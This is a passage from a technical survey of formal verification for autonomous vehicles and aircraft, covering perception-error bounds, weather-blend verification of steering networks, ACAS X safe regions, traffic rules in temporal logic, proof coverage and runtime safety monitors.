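Distance and speed are enough to describe a car driving straight towards a stationary obstacle. If the obstacle can move, its speed becomes another variable, and if the car can steer around it, so does the car's sideways position.

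Verifying 10,000 cells took 1,043 GPU-hours, or about 0.1 GPU-hours per cell. Four variables with 100 intervals each produce 10⁸ cells, which by naive extrapolation would take about 10⁷ GPU-hours, or nearly 1,200 years on one GPU. With 10,000 GPUs, the job would take about six weeks, and the company might have to repeat it whenever it retrained the network. The real total could be much lower, because a tool can use large cells where the answer is easy to prove, or higher, because extra variables tend to loosen the bounds.

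Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tried four variables on a similar braking task in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*. They added the strength of the brakes and the car's deceleration without braking, both unknown constants that the camera cannot show. After 800 seconds on an ordinary processor, their best method left 56 per cent of the starting states undecided. On another four-variable task, balancing a pole on a cart, it left 8 per cent undecided.

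These figures are not directly comparable with the extrapolation, because the starting sets were much smaller. In the braking task, the distance ranged from 6 to 8 metres and the speed from 6 to 6.4 metres per second, an area less than a two-thousandth of that of Akinwande and colleagues' grid. The proof also covered only two seconds of driving. But the results show how much a good splitting strategy can help. The better method uses simulations to find and split the variable whose splitting most changes the controller's actions. Splitting every variable equally left 27 per cent of the pole-balancing states undecided within the same time limit.

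Geng, Li and colleagues also found that, on average, 67 to 78 per cent of the over-approximation came from the surrogate and the controller network that processes its images, and the rest came from the equations of motion. They reduced it by removing the latent variables, so that their surrogate produces exactly one image for each state. They argue that latent variables without a physical meaning make the tool analyse images that the camera never produces. With the same verification software, the range of possible safety margins was 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN. But their surrogate has fixed lighting and weather, so the proof covers no variation in either. Akinwande and colleagues' single variable for the sun is a compromise between the two designs.

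### Fog and night between two images

A proof about a network can also start from a recorded image and let each pixel change by up to a fixed amount. The resulting set of images, called a pixel ball, is a reasonable model of sensor noise but not of weather or darkness.

At night, many pixels may change by half of the brightness range or more. On a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, every pixel is within 0.5 of mid-grey. If every pixel may change by 0.5, the ball of allowed images around any image includes a uniform grey picture with no road in it. No network can steer correctly from that picture, so the verifier will reject every network. A ball small enough to exclude the grey picture also excludes night images in which pixels change by 0.5 or more.

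Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, instead used sets in which all the pixels change together. At each of many points along a simulated road, they took one image in clear conditions and another from exactly the same position in fog, at night or in low sun. The verifier then considers every blend of the two:

x(s) = x_clear + s(x_cond − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1

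The image is clear when s is 0 and shows the condition at full strength when s is 1. The set has one unknown number instead of thousands, which keeps the computed bounds tight.

They tested small networks that steer a car in the CARLA simulator at a constant 8.94 metres per second (20 mph) on a highway loop and an urban arterial road. For each road, they trained one network on clear conditions only and another on clear conditions, fog, night and low sun.

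#### How much steering error is too much

The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car is 2.164 metres wide, which leaves 0.668 metres on each side. In the kinematic bicycle model, a small steering error Δδ that lasts for T seconds moves the car sideways by

y = v²T²Δδ / 2L

With an axle distance L of 3.005 metres and a T of 1.85 seconds, the car uses up its 0.668 metres if the steering is off by about 0.84 degrees, which is 0.0120 of the network's 70-degree steering limit. Ghalan and colleagues fitted T to the steering errors at which the car began to leave its lane on the highway, and kept the same value for the arterial road.

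For each point on the road, the verifier computes the most that any value of s could shift the steering from its clear-weather value. The network passes if the average shift over the lap cannot exceed the tolerance, even if s changes from point to point. On the arterial road, the calculation covers 133 points and takes a few minutes on one graphics processor. Driving every combination of ten values of s at each point would take 10¹³³ laps.

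| Road and training | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | Stayed in lane, certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
| Highway, all conditions | Stayed in lane, certified | Stayed in lane, certified | Stayed in lane, certified |
| Arterial, clear only | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
| Arterial, all conditions | Stayed in lane, not certified | Stayed in lane, not certified | Stayed in lane, certified |

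The verdicts match the simulated drives in 10 of the 12 cases. In the other two, the network drove safely but the verifier did not certify it. Ghalan and colleagues found specific sequences of strengths that push the average in these cases to about 1.2 times the tolerance, so the bounds were not too loose. But the strength in these sequences can change about every 14 metres, which is possible for fog but not for night.

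#### Failures at intermediate strengths

Fog and low sun can shift the average steering of the arterial network trained only on clear conditions more at partial strength than at full strength. Full-strength fog shifts it by 0.69 of the tolerance, but a blend with s at 0.41 shifts it by 1.01. For low sun, the shift is 0.37 at full strength and 1.87 when s is 0.60. Both full-strength shifts are within the tolerance, so a check at full strength alone would have certified the network in both conditions.

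Ghalan and colleagues treat these intermediate failures as the reason the network left its lane in both conditions. This explanation doesn't fit well, because the car drove in fog and low sun at full strength, where the calculated shift was within the tolerance. They have not yet tested the intermediate strengths by driving. The verifier's verdict was correct in both cases, but the failures it found may not be why the network left its lane.

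The averaging may hide the real cause. A steering error of three times the tolerance that lasts 1.85 seconds in one bend would move the car 2 metres sideways but barely affect an average over 133 points. Ghalan and colleagues had first tried judging the network by its worst single image, but this rejected networks that drove well. Their certificate therefore predicts lane-keeping well in these simulations but does not prove it. It also uses images from fixed positions, whereas a car that drifts sideways receives different images.

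#### Alternatives that failed

Ghalan and colleagues also tried a standard formula for fog, in which contrast falls exponentially with distance. The resulting images resembled the simulator's fog but affected the network far more strongly. They tried a dataset that pairs real photographs taken in bad and clear weather, but the photographs in each pair came from separate drives, so they also differed in viewpoint and scene. They dropped rain because the simulator's rain changes randomly over time, which a blend between two fixed images cannot represent.

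The blends are easy to verify, but they don't look exactly like milder weather. Suppose dense fog lets through half the contrast of a lane marking 10 metres away. By the standard formula, it lets through only 1 per cent at 66 metres. A blend with s at 0.41 lets through 80 per cent at 10 metres and 59 per cent at 66. Real fog that let through 80 per cent at 10 metres would let through only about 22 per cent at 66, so the blend shows distant markings that thin fog would largely hide. A blend of day and night looks more like a double exposure than dusk. A network might handle every blend correctly and still fail in weather that lies between the two images.

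### Bounding the error instead of the image

Engineers can also leave the images out of the model. They treat the camera and the perception network as one instrument that reports the true value plus an error. Justifying a bound on that error is hard, but if engineers have one, they can analyze the rest of the system with the reachability tools described earlier, regardless of the network's size.

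#### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction calculates the bound from recorded errors. Suppose an engineer records 99 runs, notes the largest perception error in each and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. There is then at least a 95 per cent probability that the largest error in a new run will be no greater than the 95th value. In general, with N recorded runs and an accepted risk α, the bound is the value at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number.

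This works for errors of any shape and requires no knowledge of the network. But the new run must be exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that shuffling all the runs would make no statistical difference. If the engineer recorded the earlier runs in summer and the new run takes place in snow, the guarantee does not apply.

Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) combine such bounds with reachability analysis in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*. They observe that perception errors often depend on the state, for example because images blur at high speed, so they divide the states into regions, give each region its own bound and share the accepted risk among the regions. If the shares add up to 5 per cent, all the bounds hold throughout a run with probability at least 95 per cent. The reachability tool then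 treats the bounds as worst-case limits, so the sets it computes contain the whole run with at least the same probability.

They tested this on Mountain Car, a standard toy problem in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb a hill. A network estimated the car's position from blurred images of 400 by 600 pixels, far larger than those in the surrogate proofs. With seven regions, the errors stayed within the bounds in 95.2 per cent of 2,000 test runs. The reachable sets were about a fifth smaller in total than those from the best earlier method, which varies the bound over time instead of by region. The computation took 256 hours, compared with 48 for the earlier method.

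For road traffic, a 5 per cent risk per run would be far too high. The proof doesn't cover a run that exceeds the bounds, though such a run may not end in a crash. Lowering the risk takes a lot of data. To get any finite bound at a risk of one in a million, an engineer needs 999,999 recorded runs, because with fewer, the position given by the formula is past the end of the sorted list. If seven regions share that risk equally, each needs about seven million runs. Simulators can supply that many, but the guarantee then covers only the simulated conditions.

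The 95 per cent figure is also an average over the recorded mix of conditions. If one run in 50 took place in fog, the errors could exceed the bounds in every foggy run and the guarantee would still hold.

#### Perception contracts

A perception contract states, for each true state x, the set M(x) of estimates that the perception system may report. It has to meet two conditions:

- Conformance: in every state and environment within an agreed range, the actual estimate lies in M(x).
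- Correctness: if every estimate lies in M(x), the controller keeps the vehicle safe.

In the following-distance example, the car needed a gap of 78 metres. A contract might limit the camera's overestimate of the gap to 5 per cent. If the speeds are exact, a car that keeps a measured gap of 82 metres has a true gap of at least 78, and the original proof still applies. Unlike a single error limit, a contract can also allow larger errors at distances where they do less harm.

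Engineers can prove correctness with existing tools. Mitra and colleagues point out that tools for verifying networks cannot check conformance, because it relates the network's estimate to the true state behind the image, which is not part of the network's input. Engineers instead compare the estimates with recorded data, as in conformal prediction, but do not necessarily attach a probability to the result.

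Contracts can also help determine where a system is safe. In a project on automated landing, researchers started with a wide range of lighting conditions and sun angles and narrowed it until they found a contract that met both requirements. In another project, researchers instead assumed that the perception network might report anything and derived which sequences of estimates would keep a taxiing aircraft safe. The result can serve as a requirement for training and testing the network.

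In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) show what happens when conformance fails. They simulated a car that follows another car and stays in its lane, in 54 scenarios with different roads, weather and controllers. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all 54. With two widely used perception networks, it was safe in the nine clear-weather scenarios and failed in all 45 with fog and rain.

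They then had the car use a contract in reverse to work out which true states could have produced each estimate, and act as though the most dangerous of them were true. This made 33 of the 45 failed scenarios safe and increased the average completion time by only 2.8 per cent. In the logs of the other 12, the true state was sometimes outside the set the car considered. On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2 per cent of the time. Miao and colleagues had proved that their correction keeps the car safe whenever the contract holds, so the proof did not cover those 12 scenarios.

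#### Errors that persist

Researchers can also calculate the probability of failure from how often the network makes each kind of mistake. Mitra and colleagues describe projects that measure these rates on labelled images and give them to a probabilistic model checker such as PRISM. Some of these projects also calculate how uncertain the rates are.

Such a model usually draws a new error at each step, but real errors tend to persist. Suppose a network misses one pedestrian in ten, averaged over all images. If the errors were independent, the chance of missing the same pedestrian in 20 consecutive images would be 10⁻²⁰. But if the network misses people in dark clothing, it may miss one of them in all 20 images. Conformal bounds over whole runs avoid this problem because they use the largest error in each run, however long that error lasts.

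All these methods need recordings that pair the network's estimates with the true values. A simulator provides the true distance to a pedestrian with every image, but on a real road somebody has to measure it in every kind of weather that the guarantee covers.

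## What gets verified instead: simpler motion, fewer conditions, single components

Verification tools can handle only models that leave out much of ordinary driving, so researchers narrow the problem to complete a proof. They simplify the vehicle's motion, restrict the conditions under which the guarantee applies, or verify one component and assume that the others work. Most published proofs combine at least two of these simplifications.

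### Simpler motion: a robot that drives in arcs

*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) studies the dynamic window algorithm, which steers wheeled robots around obstacles. The algorithm considers pairs of a forward speed and a turning speed, each of which sends the robot along a circular arc. It discards every pair that would not let the robot stop before the nearest obstacle, then picks the remaining pair that makes the most progress towards the goal. The paper proves that every pair not discarded is safe, so the result holds however the robot chooses among them.

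The modelled robot is a single point that only drives forwards and whose wheels never slip. Its exact position on an arc still involves sines and cosines, which make proofs difficult. Mitsch and colleagues instead prove only that the robot stays inside a square around its starting point, using the fact that on any arc it can't end up further from that point than the distance it has driven. The square is an over-approximation, because it includes places behind the robot that it can't reach by driving forwards for a moment.

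The proofs cover several kinds of safety, which differ in the information the robot needs about obstacles. The robot moves at speed v, brakes at rate b, accelerates at a rate of at most A, and makes decisions at most ε apart. A moving obstacle may change direction at any moment, but its speed never exceeds V.

- Static safety means that the robot never hits a stationary obstacle. It may accelerate only if the obstacle is further away than vε + ½Aε² + (v + Aε)²/2b. This is the distance that the corrected safety controller required in the example of the jumping obstacle.
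- Passive safety means that the robot is never moving when it touches an obstacle. The obstacle can approach while the robot brakes, which adds V(ε + (v + Aε)/b) to the distance.
- Passive friendly safety means that the robot also stops far enough away for the obstacle to stop. If the obstacle takes up to τ seconds to react and then brakes at b₀ or harder, this adds τV + V²/2b₀.

Suppose a delivery robot travels at 2 m/s, accelerates at up to 1 m/s², brakes at 2 m/s² and decides what to do every tenth of a second. It needs 1.3 metres of space in front of a wall. If the obstacle is instead a cart that moves at up to 2 m/s, passive safety requires 3.6 metres. Passive friendly safety requires 5.6 metres if the cart's driver takes half a second to react and brakes at 2 m/s².

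The extra 2 metres matter at a blind corner. A robot that is only passively safe may stop just beyond the corner, where an approaching cart can't avoid it. This counts as safe in the proof because the robot is stationary. But the stronger guarantee also depends on the driver's reaction time and the cart's braking ability, and the robot can measure neither.

The square shape makes the robot more cautious than necessary. Under passive safety, a person 5 metres away on the diagonal prevents it from accelerating, but a person 3.7 metres straight ahead does not. Someone walking close behind the robot can also force it to stop when it would be better to drive away. Mitsch and colleagues therefore added passive orientation safety, which makes the robot responsible only for obstacles its sensors can cover. Anyone who walks into it from behind is responsible for the collision, much as in RSS.

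They also proved that the robot stays safe when its position readings, speed readings and motors are slightly inaccurate, as long as the errors stay within set limits. The proof doesn't cover a sensor missing an obstacle in plain view.

Proving that the robot makes progress required different assumptions from proving that it is safe. For safety, it was enough to limit how fast an obstacle can move. To prove that the robot can cross an intersection, Mitsch and colleagues also had to set a minimum speed for the obstacle, because it could otherwise stay parked in the middle forever. The progress proof therefore doesn't cover delivery vans that park in the middle of the road, as they do on real streets.

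Gu, Seceleanu and colleagues, in *Model Checking Collision Avoidance of Nonlinear Autonomous Vehicles*, simplify motion in another way. They replace the vehicle's curved path with the straight segments it is trying to follow, and surround these with a margin wide enough to contain its steering errors. The width of the margin has to come from a separate analysis of the vehicle's steering. If no obstacle enters the margin, the real vehicle is safe. An obstacle may enter the margin without touching the vehicle, so the check can raise false alarms. Gu and colleagues then divide time into steps, which lets a model checker search the possible movements exhaustively. The model checker calls the collision-avoidance algorithm as ordinary C code, so nobody has to translate it into equations.

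### Fewer conditions: two aircraft in straight flight

ACAS X is a collision-avoidance system for aircraft that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to replace the older TCAS. When another aircraft (the intruder) comes too close, ACAS X advises the pilot to climb, descend or limit the current vertical speed, but never to turn. It is meant to prevent near collisions, in which two aircraft are within 500 feet (152 metres) of each other horizontally and 100 feet (30 metres) vertically.

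ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, takes its advice to pilots from a large table of scores, which its designers computed from a probabilistic model of how aircraft move. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) states that a direct proof would have to consider at least half a trillion cases. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) instead works out a safe region for each piece of advice, a set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advice will avoid a near collision. It proves this with the theorem prover KeYmaera and then compares the regions with the table.

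Suppose an aircraft is flying level toward an intruder directly ahead at the same altitude, and the two are closing at 800 feet per second (about 880 km/h). ACAS X tells the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or faster. In the model, the aircraft accelerates upward at a quarter of gravity or more, so a pilot who reacts at once reaches that rate within 3.1 seconds and gains 100 feet within 5.6 seconds. The intruder must not come within 500 feet horizontally before then, so the advice is safe only if the intruder is at least 4,900 feet away when ACAS X gives it. If the pilot flies level for another 5 seconds before reacting, the required distance rises to 8,900 feet.

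A formula that checks every future moment in this way is easy to understand and to use in a proof, but *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) points out that it takes too long to evaluate in a real aircraft. Jeannin and colleagues therefore wrote a second description by hand, which gives the boundary of each region as a series of curves and lines and needs only simple arithmetic for each case. They proved that it matches the formula.

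The proof assumes that the aircraft has exact data on its own and the intruder's position and speed, that the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed, and that the pilot follows the advice within a set time. It also assumes that there is only one intruder, which has no collision-avoidance system of its own. Jeannin and colleagues defend these assumptions by arguing that most aircraft fly straight most of the time.

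#### What the comparison found

The table was compared with the safe regions at all 648,591,384,375 of its grid points. With a pilot delay of 3 seconds, the table gave advice outside the safe region at 2.3 per cent of the points (about 15 billion), although safe advice was available. The other 97.7 per cent were not all proved safe, because they include points where no advice was provably safe.

In one of the failures, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. The intruder is 4,000 feet ahead and 1,200 feet higher, descending at the same rate. If neither pilot does anything, the two reach the same altitude after 12 seconds, while they are still more than 1,800 feet apart, and the climbing aircraft then passes about 1,000 feet above the intruder. But the advisory in the table is not to climb. If the pilot obeys, the aircraft gains only 155 feet while levelling off, the intruder descends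 1,111 feet, and they pass about 67 feet apart vertically. Jeannin and colleagues traced this mainly to an inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet, and the developers began to correct it.

Most of the 15 billion points were less serious. ACAS X often starts with mild advice and strengthens it later, to avoid disturbing pilots unnecessarily, but the proof assumed that the pilot would follow the initial advice forever. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) extended the regions to include advice that a later correction can make safe. The number of failures fell to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how quickly and sharply the pilot was assumed to react.

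The paper describes the comparison as a thorough test and not a verification. The comparison covered only the grid points, but ACAS X interpolates between them in flight. It also left out the adjustments ACAS X makes during flight, for example when the ground is near.

Cleaveland and colleagues later dropped the assumption that the intruder flies straight. They treated the encounter as a game in which the intruder may change its vertical speed or direction within set limits, even in ways that make a collision more likely. They proved that if the aircraft starts in a suitable region, its pilot always has some manoeuvre that avoids a near collision. The aircraft must be able to outmanoeuvre the intruder, since no strategy works against a more agile opponent. This guarantee differs from the earlier one because the pilot may not choose the safe manoeuvre. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen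 in Germany after TCAS and air traffic control had given conflicting advice.

#### Conditions for a car

Cars rarely travel in conditions as simple as straight flight, so a manufacturer has to decide which conditions to exclude. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian, 2022) starts with a car that drives itself within its lane at up to 100 km/h and must never hit anything in front of it. Without further assumptions, no tool can prove that the car meets this requirement. The manufacturer might limit the feature to Gothenburg in daytime, but a proof about the car's motion requires numbers, such as how hard the car can brake and how often its controller runs. Somebody then has to show that these numbers hold in Gothenburg in daytime.

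### Single components: the software that decides

The proofs by Selvaraj and colleagues cover only the car's safety controller, which overrides dangerous requests from the ordinary driving software. A separate component supplies a critical position on the road and the car's maximum allowed speed there. If that speed is 10 metres per second, the position is 50 metres ahead and the car can brake at 4 m/s², the car may now travel at up to √(10² + 2 × 4 × 50), or about 22 metres per second.

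As with RSS, the ordinary driving software can be a black box, so engineers can change or retrain it without repeating the proof. But the proof assumes that the critical position is correct. If the component that supplies it overlooks a stationary lorry, the car will still hit the lorry, even if the safety controller works exactly as proved.

Verifying existing software is harder than designing a component with a proof in mind. In *Formal Verification of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Selvaraj (2019) reports that he and his colleagues tried three formal methods on decision software already in use in an autonomous vehicle. They concluded that no single method was enough, and they found it hard to choose how much detail to include in the model and the requirements.

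In *Towards a Two-layer Framework for Verifying Autonomous Vehicles*, Gu, Marinescu and colleagues propose splitting the software of a driverless wheel loader into two layers, according to what can be checked exhaustively. One layer plans a route on a grid with known, stationary obstacles, and a tool could search all its states. The other handles continuous movement and obstacles that appear on the way, for which they only estimate probabilities from simulated runs. A building site is a favourable place to start because it has few traffic rules and the loader can wait indefinitely without holding up vehicles behind it.

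#### Contracts between suppliers

A carmaker often can't inspect the components it wants to verify. Burgio, Ferrando and Villani (2024), in *Open Challenges in the Formal Verification of Autonomous Driving*, point out that a modern vehicle contains hardware and software from many companies, some of them competitors, which may not disclose how their products work. They recommend assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each supplier states what its component needs from the rest of the car (the assumptions) and what it delivers in return (the guarantees). The carmaker then proves that every component's assumptions follow from the guarantees of the others and from stated facts about the environment.

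For example, suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second towards a person standing still in its lane, and three suppliers offer these contracts:

- Camera: in daylight, it reports any person within 40 metres in at most 0.3 seconds.
- Planner: if it receives such a report, it requests full braking within 0.1 seconds.
- Brakes: on request, they slow the car at 4 m/s² or more.

The car travels 4.5 metres before the camera reports the person, another 1.5 metres before the planner responds and 28.1 metres while braking. It stops after about 34 metres, with 6 to spare, and the carmaker has shown this without seeing any source code.

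If a software update makes the camera take 0.8 seconds in some situations, the car would then need almost 42 metres to stop and would hit the person at about 13 km/h. The planner and the brakes would still meet their contracts. The carmaker's calculation is correct, but it applies only when all three contracts hold. The same collision could happen at dusk even if every contract were met, because the camera supplier's contract covers only daylight.

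Contracts can also go wrong when they depend on each other. Suppose car A's contract is to stay in its lane as long as car B does, and car B's contract is to stay in its lane as long as car A does. If both leave their lanes at the same moment, neither has broken its contract. A valid proof has to rule this out, for instance by showing that neither car can be the first to leave its lane.

Perception components make such contracts especially hard to write because their suppliers can usually promise only a success rate. Burgio and colleagues worked with a converted Citroën Mehari that monitors its driver through a chain of image-processing steps and also receives data from cameras on street poles in Modena. They call calculating a whole system's accuracy from the accuracies of its parts an open problem. If each of three steps is right 95 per cent of the time and the result is right only when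 all three are, the overall accuracy could be anywhere from 85 to 95 per cent, depending on how often the steps fail on the same images. A supplier's data sheet is unlikely to include that information.

*On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) reports a survey in which a quarter of the 32 practitioners who answered a question about bugs had found some specific to reused software. The causes they listed include version conflicts and adaptations with unintended effects. Written contracts could expose some of these conflicts before anyone drives the car, provided suppliers update the contracts along with the software.

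### Traffic rules as formulas

A car also has to obey traffic rules, and a verifier can check this only if somebody has translated the rules into logic. Researchers mostly use temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Linear temporal logic describes only the order of events. Metric temporal logic adds time limits, such as "within 5 seconds", and signal temporal logic also includes measured quantities such as speed.

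A speed limit is easy to express in signal temporal logic:

G[0,T] (v(t) < v_max)

G means "always", so the formula requires the speed v to stay below the limit from the start of a drive until time T. Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues review many such translations in *Formal Methods to Comply with Rules of the Road in Autonomous Driving*. Researchers have formalised German rules for motorways and for overtaking, parts of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, and standards for adaptive cruise control. RSS also exists in this form. For motorways, one group used court decisions as well as the written law.

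The motorway rules mostly concern lanes, speeds and gaps, which a car can measure, but somebody still has to replace ordinary words with numbers. For example, a rule about vehicles that accelerate needs a threshold above which a change in speed counts as accelerating.

Small differences between a rule and its formula can matter. Mehdipour and colleagues illustrate linear temporal logic with a rule that whenever a pedestrian is on the road, the car must slow down until she reaches the pavement:

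G (pedestrian on road → (slowing down U pedestrian on pavement))

U stands for "until". A car that has stopped to let the pedestrian cross breaks this rule as written, because a stationary car is no longer slowing down. The standard definition of "until" also requires the second event to happen eventually, so if the pedestrian never leaves the road, the car breaks the rule whatever it does. The formula is only an illustration and is easy to repair, but formalizing a full traffic code would offer many opportunities for similar mistakes.

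Conflicting rules, such as staying in lane and keeping clear of a parked van, also have to be ranked, just as the dangers at a closed lane do. Mehdipour and colleagues give an example that ranks keeping clear of pedestrians above staying in lane, and staying in lane above the speed limit. They found only a few studies on such priorities, and no consensus on how far autonomous vehicles should follow such complex rules.

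Other rules depend on judgement or custom. The rules of the road include informal expectations of reasonable driving and differ between countries and even between towns. The California PATH list includes "appropriate" right-of-way decisions, for which there is no obvious formula. Researchers could define "appropriate" for one type of junction, but drivers also decide who goes first by eye contact, a wave or a slight movement forward, and the car would first have to recognise these signals.

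### Three meanings of coverage

The table compares the main proofs in this section.

| System | Modelled | Left out | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground robot (passive safety) | Forward motion in arcs, obstacles with a speed limit | Wheel slip, obstacles that the sensors miss | The robot is stationary in any collision |
| ACAS X (2015 and 2016) | Two aircraft in straight flight, a pilot who complies in time | Sensor errors, turns, further aircraft | No near collision if the advice is within its safe region |
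| ACAS X as a game (2021) | An intruder that manoeuvres within limits | Intruders that are more agile than the aircraft | The pilot always has a manoeuvre that avoids a near collision |
| In-lane safety controller | Motion along a line, any requested acceleration within limits | Steering, errors in the critical position | The car never exceeds the permitted speed at or beyond the critical position |
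| Collision-avoidance algorithm | Straight path segments with a margin, moving obstacles | Steering errors larger than the margin | The vehicle reaches its destination without a collision |

Developers often summarise such results by their coverage, but the word can refer to three different quantities:

- State coverage is the share of the model's states that the proof includes.
- Condition coverage is the share of the operational design domain in which the proof's assumptions hold.
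- Exposure coverage is the share of actual driving during which all the assumptions hold.

A proof can have full state coverage and very little exposure coverage. The following-distance proof in KeYmaera X, for example, covers every speed and gap that satisfies its starting condition. A taxi company's design domain might consist of 20 combinations of road type and weather. If the proof's braking limits hold in five of them, condition coverage is 25 per cent. If those five are common, the taxis might spend 600 of every 1,000 hours in them. But for most of that time they are turning, changing lanes, approaching junctions or driving with no car ahead. If they simply follow another car for 120 of those 600 hours, the proof applies to 120 of every 1,000 hours, so exposure coverage is 12 per cent.

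Hours are also a poor measure of danger. If only 3 per cent of the company's crashes happen during those 120 hours, a perfect following-distance controller can prevent at most that 3 per cent.

The ACAS X results show the same difference. The comparison included every grid point in the table, and most flying is in a straight line. But ACAS X matters only in the rare minutes when two aircraft are close together, and an aircraft that has come too close to another may well be turning. All large passenger aircraft already had to carry TCAS in 2015, so when two airliners meet, the other pilot is likely to receive advice too. The 2015 model doesn't allow for an intruder that follows that advice.

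Condition coverage is probably the easiest of the three to overstate, because people choose which conditions the design domain includes. Leaving out a difficult condition raises the coverage percentage without making the car safer.

### The case for partial proofs

Despite these limits, partial proofs have found faults in real designs. The ACAS X developers improved their system after studying the failures that Jeannin and colleagues sent them, and used many of the remaining failures as stress tests. Gu and colleagues used their model checker to find bugs in a state-of-the-art collision-avoidance algorithm and then to prove that an improved version was free of them. Selvaraj and colleagues compared five versions of the in-lane controller and found that small changes in its decision logic created dangerous edge cases.

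Testing might also have found some of these faults. The ACAS X team had independently discovered a fault similar to the "do not climb" case through simulation. But the search with safe regions was systematic, and for each failure it also identified advice that would have been safe, which makes the fault easier to correct.

A partial proof can also remain useful after the product it was written for changes. The ACAS X safe regions use symbols for quantities such as the pilot's delay, so they apply to later versions of the table without a new proof. Repeating the comparison took about eight days on a cluster of 480 processor cores. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) reports that the original proof took hundreds of hours of human interaction with the prover, and presents a method that derives the boundaries of such regions automatically.

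The strongest practical argument for verifying single components is that a small verified component, such as the in-lane safety controller, can limit the damage from a large unverified one. This is most useful when the main risk is that the unverified component requests a dangerous action. It would have helped little in the Waymo construction-zone incidents if the software failed to recognise the closure.

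There is still little evidence that these methods work on full-scale products. *Testing, Validation, and Verification of Robotic and Autonomous Systems*, by Araujo, Mousavi and Varshosaz, reviews 195 studies on testing or formal verification published up to 2022. Many of the studies did not rigorously measure how well their method worked, and very few showed that it could be used in industry. ACAS X is unusual in this respect because the researchers worked with the development team while the design could still change.

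## Checking on the road that the model still holds

A car whose software assumes dry-road braking will follow too closely in the rain, and the proof behind the software cannot reveal the mistake. The car's sensors might reveal it, because they measure how hard the car actually brakes. Many researchers therefore keep the model simple enough to verify and add a runtime monitor, software that checks during operation whether the behaviour of the vehicle and its surroundings still matches the model's assumptions. When a check fails, the vehicle switches to a fallback, usually a simple manoeuvre such as braking to a stop.

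*Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fulton, Hunt and colleagues, 2020) lists three assumptions behind existing proofs that fail in real autonomous vehicles: that the system has the positions of all relevant objects, at least within some error bound; that the designer knows every action the vehicle and everyone around it might take; and that the equations of motion predict the effects of those actions accurately enough. A monitor can test the equations fairly directly by comparing predicted with measured motion. It can test the assumption about other people's actions only when somebody does something the designer didn't anticipate. It can hardly test the positions at all, because it gets them from the same sensors as the system it is checking.

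### A monitor derived from a proof

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) presents a method for turning a safety proof into a monitor. Its running example is a water tank that must not overflow. A controller chooses the flow f into the tank at least once every ε seconds. If the tank has a capacity of m litres and contains x litres, the proof allows f to be at most (m − x)/ε, so the tank cannot overflow before the next decision.

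A water-level alarm that goes off when the tank overflows is too late to be useful. ModelPlex produces three earlier checks. Suppose the tank holds 10 litres and contains 9.4, and the controller runs every second, so the inflow limit is 0.6 litres per second.

- The controller monitor checks each command before it takes effect. If the software requests 0.8 litres per second, the monitor discards the request and substitutes an action that the proof covers, such as closing the inlet.
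- The model monitor compares successive measurements. After a second at 0.5 litres per second, the tank should contain 9.9 litres. If the sensor reports 9.7, there may be a leak or a stuck valve, and the proof no longer applies.
- The prediction monitor allows for a limited error in the model. If the real flow may differ from the chosen one by 0.2 litres per second, a command of 0.5 could bring the level to 10.1 litres, so the monitor permits at most 0.4.

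The model monitor checks whether any run of the model leads from the previous measurement to the current one. Checking this directly would require solving differential equations and trying every possible choice while the system is running. ModelPlex avoids this by using KeYmaera X in advance to reduce the question to arithmetic. For the tank, the main condition is that the new level equals the old level plus the flow times the elapsed time. Even a slight ripple would make an exact check fail, so an engineer has to add some slack.

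### Two controllers and a switch

ModelPlex also needs a controller to switch to. It follows the simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. Kobayashi and colleagues describe its three parts: an advanced controller, which may be a neural network that nobody can verify; a baseline controller simple enough to verify; and a decision module that chooses between them. The advanced controller normally drives, so passengers get a smoother, faster ride, and the proof has to cover only the other two parts.

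The decision module must switch to the baseline controller while that controller can still keep the car safe. Suppose a car has to stop before a set point on the hard shoulder. At 20 m/s, braking at 4 m/s², it needs 50 metres. The two-cycle check in Kobayashi and colleagues' model assumes that the advanced controller might accelerate as hard as it can for two more cycles. With cycles of 0.1 seconds and acceleration of 2 m/s², the car would cover another 4 metres and then need 52 metres to stop. The decision module therefore has to switch about 56 metres before the point. It returns control to the advanced controller only when two more cycles of full acceleration would be safe.

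An ordinary simplex monitor checks the controller's decisions. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), ModelPlex monitors differ because they come with a proof of correctness and also check the rest of the model, including the physics.

In *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019) tested such a monitor on a simulated car that follows a route made of straight lines and circular arcs. They proved that the car obeys the speed limit whenever it reaches a waypoint, and a verified toolchain ensured that the guarantee also holds for the machine code. The proof's motion model lets the car deviate from the ideal path by up to a set tolerance, here 1 metre. If a check fails, the car brakes as hard as it can.

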